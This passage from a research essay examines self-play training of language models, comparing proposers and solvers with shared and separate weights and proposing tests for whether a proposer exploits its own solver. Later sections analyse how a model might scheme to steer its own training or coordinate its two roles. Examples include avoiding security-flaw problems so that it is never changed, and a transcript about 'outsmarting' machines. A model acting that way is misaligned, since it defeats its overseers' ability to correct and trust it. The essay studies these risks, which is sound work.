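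| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | +4.4 |

The trained proposer did better with all six models, by an average of 2.4 points. The table gives one score for each version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so any single difference could be chance. But six differences in the same direction would be unlikely if training the proposer had no effect. With a frozen proposer, the solver still achieved between 51% and 91% of the gain it made with a trained one.

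Zhang and colleagues explain that a frozen proposer's questions stop becoming harder or more varied, so the solver soon masters them. But in their measurements, a trained proposer's questions didn't become noticeably harder either. GPT-5 mini rated their difficulty between about 1.8 and 2.2 throughout 200 steps. However, the share of the proposer's output that was usable rose from about 15% to over 35%, and the share of its answers that GPT-5 mini agreed with rose from 50% to 59%. Training may therefore have helped mainly by giving the solver more questions and better answers. These measurements come from a version of PasoDoble that trains the two roles in turn, whereas the table comes from the version that trains them together.

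In the Lean system that Bailey and colleagues built, a frozen proposer ran out of useful exercises. The solver learned to prove most of what the proposer wrote, which left it little to practise on except the target theorems. It still proved more targets than a solver trained on the targets alone, but fewer than with a trained proposer. Even the proposer whose theorems became long and cluttered was more useful than the frozen one. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed model to write related problems. A fixed proposer may work well enough if it can write a wide enough range of problems for the time available.

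Training the proposer made a larger difference in Search Self-play, about five points, but Lu and colleagues gained little more by training it more intensively. Normally the proposer learns from one question at a time, while the solver learns by comparing five attempts at the same question. When the proposer also learned from groups of five, the average rose only from 49.5% to 50.9%, and generating the text for each step took six times as long. When the proposer learned from groups but the solver learned from single attempts, the average fell to 46.5%, so learning from groups helped the solver more than the proposer.

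### Is the proposer the critical component?

Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer in Absolute Zero is "the critical component for improvement", based on the variety and growing difficulty of its questions. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model without rewarding the proposer, but they report only its entropy (how varied its output is) and not its accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the proposer's training contributed to accuracy. The solver-only run in *CompassPlay* suggests that the contribution is modest, at least for the seven-billion-parameter model.

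In all of Chae and colleagues' runs, output became less varied, as measured by entropy, but it stayed more varied when they didn't reward the proposer. They suggest that updating one model for two roles doubles the pressure that reduces variety. The loss of variety could eventually undermine the proposer's reward, which depends on the solver being inconsistent.

They also argue that no choice of problems can take the solver beyond what the original model could do. They treat each update as a reweighting of the answers that the model already gives:

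π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to problem x, w is larger for answers that earned more reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. On this account, the proposer determines which of the solver's existing answers get strengthened but can't add new ones.

The strict version of this argument rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. Chae and colleagues give another version for answers that are merely very unlikely, but it only limits how much their probability can grow in one step, and small increases could add up over many steps. The formula also treats each problem separately. A real update changes parameters that the model uses for all problems, so practice on one can make a new answer to another more likely. Their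 measurements, in which the original models caught up when given many attempts, are better evidence of a limit than the formula.

### How practice in one role helps the other

The main argument for sharing weights is that training in one role can also improve the other. OPT-Zero is a favourable case because its two roles do similar work. The proposer writes a story about, say, a factory choosing how much to make of each of two products, along with the equations that describe the choice and a program that finds the best answer. The solver sees only the story and has to write the equations and the program itself.

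Jiang and colleagues found that training a model to propose problems also made it better at solving them, and vice versa. When they rewarded only the proposer, the model's average score on the optimisation tests rose from 56.2% to 69.1%. When they rewarded only the solver, the proposer's programs also became more accurate.

Part of this may come from learning the required format and the optimisation software, which both roles use. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 13.8% to 80.8% in only 15 rounds of OPT-Zero. With so little training, it seems more likely that the model learned how to present its work than that it learned so much about optimisation.

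Practice at proposing carried over to solving much less in systems where the two roles do different work. PasoDoble's proposer can often find the answer in the passage it reads. On the benchmarks, a trained proposer averaged 27.8%, compared with 24.6% for a solver straight after the warm-up and 39.6% for the solver trained alongside it. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the proposer's shortfall to its unfamiliarity with the solver's format. Sundaram and colleagues found that SOAR's trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems.

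We expect Absolute Zero to fall in between. Its proposer writes programs, as its solver does in induction tasks, but never has to work out a program's output. SQLM's arithmetic proposer gets even less relevant practice, since it is prompted not to solve the problem.

Unlike Absolute Zero, OPT-Zero also doesn't reward its proposer directly for the solver's failures, so the proposer's and solver's updates are less likely to change the model in conflicting ways.

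However, the two roles share weights in every version in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, so the results don't show whether separate weights would do worse. OPT-Zero's 6.5-point gain from rewarding the proposer could have come from the extra practice or from better problems, which a separate proposer could also have supplied.

### Shared and separate weights on the same task

Zhang and colleagues made the direct comparison using Qwen3-1.7B. In the shared version, they warmed up one model on examples from both roles, then trained it on both roles' rewards.

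| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 24.6 | 26.7 |
| After self-play | 38.3 | 35.1 |
| Gain | 13.6 | 8.4 |

The shared model started higher but finished lower, about a point below even the separate solver that trained with a frozen proposer. In this case, sharing weights lowered the final score slightly more than leaving the proposer untrained did.

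Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate models are consistently better, but this conclusion rests on one comparison with one small model, and the two versions had different starting points. The final scores also depend on when training stops. The separate solver's accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, moved between 61% and 67% for most of the run, and the published score of 66.7% is its highest point. The shared model scored 61.4%, which is within that range. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the two were almost equal.

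If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Two separate models have twice as many parameters between them, and each can specialise. PasoDoble's proposer also supplies the answers, so a model that shares weights may be more likely to make the same mistake in both roles and be rewarded for it. Absolute Zero uses an executor, which would remove that problem, so the result might not apply to it.

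The loop can break down whether the weights are separate or shared. The cluttered Lean theorems and R-Zero's decline occurred in systems with separate weights, while the Python collapse in *Survive or Collapse* and the loss of valid questions in Search Self-play occurred in systems with shared weights. In each case, the rewards or the choice of training problems explain the failure more directly than the weights do.

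### A test with swapped solvers

None of these comparisons shows whether a proposer exploits weaknesses specific to its own solver, because accuracy after training could rise or fall for many other reasons. A more direct test would take two equally able models that have each been through self-play and give each proposer's problems to both solvers.

If a proposer has only learned to write hard problems, both solvers should fail on them about equally often. If it has learned its own solver's weaknesses, that solver should fail more often than the other. In the invented results below, A's problems are harder than B's on average by the same amount in both cases.

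| Source of the problems | A fails (general difficulty only) | B fails (general difficulty only) | A fails (own weaknesses targeted) | B fails (own weaknesses targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer A | 60% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Proposer B | 45% | 45% | 40% | 50% |

Let f(i, j) be the failure rate of solver j on problems from proposer i. The extra failure on a solver's own problems is

E = ½ · [f(A, A) + f(B, B) − f(A, B) − f(B, A)]

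This is zero in the first case and 10 percentage points in the second. The subtraction removes any difference in how hard the two proposers' problems are and any overall difference between the solvers. It works less well when failure rates are close to 0 or 100%, because there is little room for a difference to show.

The test's reference answers should come from an executor or proof checker, because otherwise a solver that shares its proposer's mistakes would appear to do unusually well on that proposer's problems. The test should also include every valid problem from each proposer. If the experimenters kept only the problems that the proposer's own solver had already failed, they would be targeting that solver's weaknesses themselves, rather than testing whether the proposer does.

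They should also run the test with the proposers from before training. Models may already happen to write problems that suit them or that don't, so only an increase in E would show that the reward had taught the proposers to exploit their own solvers.

The test would take much less compute than training. If each solver makes one attempt at 400 problems from each proposer, the standard error of E is at most about 2.5 points, so a difference of 10 points would be easy to detect. Detecting a difference of one or two points would take thousands of problems.

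A positive result still wouldn't show that sharing weights was responsible, since a separate proposer can also learn a solver's weaknesses from its rewards. To find out, experimenters would have to train a shared proposer and a separate one against equally able solvers and compare E for the two. It would also help to test a solver trained separately from the same base model. If it failed on the same problems as the proposer's own solver, the weaknesses would come from the base model rather than one particular set of trained weights.

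None of the studies described here ran this test. Some came close by giving the same self-generated problems to different solvers, but those solvers were earlier or later versions of one model, or a stronger teacher. Chae and colleagues, for example, gave 800 deduction questions from different stages of Absolute Zero's training to both the trained model and the original, with eight attempts per question. The original model is weaker overall and has many of the same tendencies, so a difference in their solve rates can't show whether the proposer had found weaknesses specific to the trained solver.

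## What follows if the proposer treats the solver as itself

A proposer can find a solver's weaknesses by trial and error whether or not the two share weights. Sharing would matter more if the model began to choose problems differently because the solver is the same model. It might then write problems to influence how training changes it, or to earn more total reward across the two roles than it could by competing with itself. None of the studies described here observed either behaviour, so the case for expecting them rests on an argument, some of whose steps are much stronger than others.

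### From influence to steering

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer before any weights change, so the reward for a problem does not depend on whether practice on it later makes the solver better or worse.

The problem does change the weights, though. The algorithm updates the same parameters on both the problem and the solver's answers, so each problem affects the later proposer as well as the later solver. But rewarding the proposer made only a modest difference to accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the average score of their general seven-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

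A proposer can influence later versions of the model without having a reason to use that influence. Suppose it can write one problem with an expected reward of 0.65 or another with 0.60, and practice on the second would make later versions much better at earning rewards. A myopic policy, meaning one that maximizes only present reward, will choose the first.

Getting from influence to deliberate steering requires a further premise. One possibility is that the model has goals that extend beyond the current training step. Another is that it cares only about present reward but treats its own choice as evidence of what the same weights do elsewhere, such as in the solver's role.

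Neither is necessary in *CompassPlay*, because the experimenters chose the direction that the proposer's reward favours. The worry about Absolute Zero and SQLM is that a proposer might steer the weights in a direction nobody chose.

### Goals beyond the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a period an episode if training does not penalize a model for ignoring what happens afterward. By this definition, the proposer's episode in Absolute Zero ends with the solver's eight attempts. A beyond-episode goal concerns something that happens after the episode ends.

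Carlsmith distinguishes models that simply want a high reward on the episode from "schemers", which seek it to gain power later. A schemer might try to score well so that training doesn't change its goals. In a hypothetical example he takes from earlier work, a robot wants to reach place B, but its training rewards it for going to place A. It goes to A until training ends, and then goes to B.

Self-play would give a model that treats the solver as itself another way to avoid being changed by training. Suppose its goal were to stay bad at finding security flaws in code. In ordinary training, it would have to fail on purpose whenever such a problem came up, and lose reward each time. As a proposer, it could avoid writing those problems, and it would lose no reward if other problems earned as much. The gap would also look unintentional, since a proposer may never write some kinds of problem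 simply because they are unlikely under its weights.

The main objection is that the reward doesn't favour such goals. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded text more likely, but as *Scheming AIs* acknowledges, this doesn't determine which goals a model acquires, if any. Training also discourages steering that lowers reward. A proposer that passes over higher-reward problems will tend to score below average, so the algorithm makes those choices less likely. This doesn't rule out steering that leaves reward unchanged, as in the security example, but the goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's earlier training.

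In 2023, Carlsmith knew of no model that had begun to scheme in this way on its own. There is now evidence of a related behaviour. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that saved training versions of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted. OpenAI calls acting on such beliefs reward-seeking, whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to avoid modification. So models in training can reason about how they earn reward, which a schemer would need to do, but this doesn't show that they have goals beyond the episode.

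### Taking one's own choice as evidence

A model could also coordinate with itself without any long-term goals. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 forum post, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. An agent that cares only about its own episode would seem to gain by pressing, unless it believes that the previous agent reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and its total is 0, so it expects to do better by refraining.

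This reasoning is sound under evidential decision theory, where the value of a choice depends on what it indicates about the world. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice brings about matters, and the agent can't change what its predecessor did, so it should press. In self-play, the other party doesn't have to be in the past. A proposer could reason that if it writes problems that suit both roles, the solver, which has the same weights, will probably answer in a way that suits both.

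Some language models do reason like this when a prompt tells them that another player is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves and said little about the common good.

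The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often treating the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Some of the cooperation may have been prompted by the mention of a similarity score, because three models cooperated even when the prompt said the score was unavailable.

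There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to self-play. First, Kundu and colleagues told the models about the similarity, while in Absolute Zero the solver is described as "a test subject" in the proposer prompts, and the solver prompts don't include who wrote the problem. Second, the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose between the same two actions. In the formal model that Kundu and colleagues propose, a player who considers switching strategy expects the other to make the same switch with probability b, which ranges from 0 for players who decide independently to 1 for exact copies. But when a proposer switches from problems about loops to problems about strings, the solver has no equivalent switch to make. Because the two roles involve different tasks, the proposer may have little evidence about the solver's next answer even if their weights are identical.

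*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 post, raises the further objection that a myopic training process selects against this kind of cooperation when it lowers present reward. If cooperation raises the reward, training will reinforce it. A later commenter on the button post says the result may depend on the algorithm. The commenter expects methods that reward individual actions to favour defection, while selection between whole policies might allow agents to collude.

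### A learner that plays its own past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already tested that difference in a very simple setting in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They asked when a learner will change its own future situation to get more reward, even though its designers meant it to consider only the present. In one test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

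| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but one point less at the next step. A myopic learner should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it is responding to an incentive that the designers meant to hide from it.

With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that made each action more or less likely according to its immediate reward, the learner almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners began to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's updates still used only the immediate reward.

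Krueger and colleagues identified two causes, which closely match the two conditions in the argument about self-play. One was a longer time horizon. When they replaced the population with an outer training loop, the learners cooperated if the loop maximised the total reward over several steps, but not if it used a single step. The other was the correlation between a learner's present and past actions. To isolate it, they used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

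A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let q be the share of the learner's experience in which its previous action was the same as its current one. The average rewards are then

defect: 0.5 − q  
cooperate: q − 1

so cooperation looks better whenever q is above 0.75. A learner that goes through long spells of one action or the other can easily pass that point. It doesn't need any notion of itself, because the correlation in its data has the same effect as evidential reasoning.

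Absolute Zero's algorithm descends from REINFORCE and credits each text with its own immediate reward, so the reassuring result applies most closely here. But the learner in that test had a single adjustable number, while a language model may use ideas about copies and cooperation from its earlier training. Researchers also select between whole policies when they compare several runs and keep the best model, though with so few candidates this selection is weak. SOAR's reward deliberately has a longer horizon of ten training steps.

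Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's sacrifice benefited a different learner. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, though it remained as high as 20% in one. Moving them didn't work in the simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests.

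### What coordination would earn

Even a model that could coordinate its two roles would need something to gain from it. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's and solver's basic rewards, weighted equally, add up to the same total at any solve rate above zero, so coordination would gain almost nothing. If the penalty for wrong answers is included, a coordinating pair would choose problems that the solver always gets right.

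Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite. As their general seven-billion-parameter model trained, the programs it proposed became more complex and more varied by every measure they recorded. The proposer's programs were also slightly more convoluted than the ones the solver wrote to do the same job.

SQLM offers more to gain. The table is a worked example from its published reward rules with four rollouts, and doesn't describe observed behaviour.

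| The solver's four answers | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three match | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| At most two match | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All differ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two coordinating roles would therefore aim for three matching answers and one dissent, whether or not the majority was right.

The solver can't arrange this exactly, since it samples its four answers separately and none of them depends on the others. Suppose that it gives one answer with probability q and a single alternative otherwise. The expected total is

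1 + 3x − 3x², where x = q(1 − q)

This is 1 when the solver always gives the same answer, 1.46 when q is 0.75, and 1.56 when the two answers are equally likely. Coordination could therefore add at most about 0.56 per problem.

SQLM's training would reinforce only the proposer's half of such an arrangement. The proposer gets more reward for problems that split the solver's answers, so it would learn to write them even without trying to cooperate. The solver would have to keep its answers split, but each dissenting answer gets a reward of 0 and becomes less likely. A better sign of coordination would therefore be a solver whose answers stayed divided on problems it had practised many times, when the vote should have made them agree. A high combined reward wouldn't be evidence of coordination, because the proposer can learn to split the answers without it. Chen and colleagues found that their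 solver became much more accurate at multiplication, which is hard to reconcile with a solver that deliberately keeps its answers split.

### The transcript about outsmarting machines

At step 132 of its Absolute Zero training, the Llama model wrote a plan for a convoluted function that would outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" and keep "machine learning models such as Snippi" guessing. Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend further work on safety.

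Their caption doesn't name the role, but the text is about designing a function whose output is hard to deduce from its input, which is the proposer's job in a deduction task. The wording also closely follows the proposer's prompt, under which the program must require "deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input". The text opens with a command to design the function and refers to "your peers". It reads more like an exaggerated copy of the instructions than a plan the model made for itself.

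If the "intelligent machines" include the solver, the proposer treats it in this passage as an opponent, not as another instance of itself. This is weak evidence against the proposer identifying with the solver, because the prompt had already described the solver as someone else taking a test. For induction problems, the prompt is friendlier and invites the proposer to leave the test subject a helpful message. Helpful messages written in response would likewise reflect the prompt more than how the model regards the solver.

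One sample can show that the model is able to produce such text, but not how often it does so or whether self-play made it more likely. Testing the effect of self-play would require samples from the same model before training. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages from the Llama model but print only this one, without the function that followed or the solver's results on it, so we don't know whether the talk of outsmarting led to a harder problem.

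In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter raised a more specific danger. A proposer might discover that some problems are hard because the solver is reluctant to do them, for example because they resemble hacking. Training would then reward the solver for overcoming its reluctance, which might make it more willing to do harmful things in general. Another participant thought the danger came from learning from a reward signal instead of human data, not from the model's control over its own training.

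Later tests of Absolute Zero's models fit either view. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the released Qwen models, which have seven and fourteen billion parameters, with the same models before self-play. After self-play, all of them gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests, and the coding models refused fewer requests for risky code. When they repeated the training on the two smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They had no comparison model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of coding problems, so the decline may have little to do with who wrote the problems. They also didn't test the Llama model or study how proposers describe the solver.

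An experiment could test this by changing only how the proposer's prompt describes the solver. One version would keep "a test subject", another would say "a different model", and a third would explain that the solver has the same weights and that both roles will train on the results. If being told this leads to coordination, Absolute Zero's proposer should write easier problems in the third version than in the second. The experiment should make this comparison both before and after self-play, since a model may respond to the word "same" because of its earlier training, as the models in the prisoner's dilemma did.
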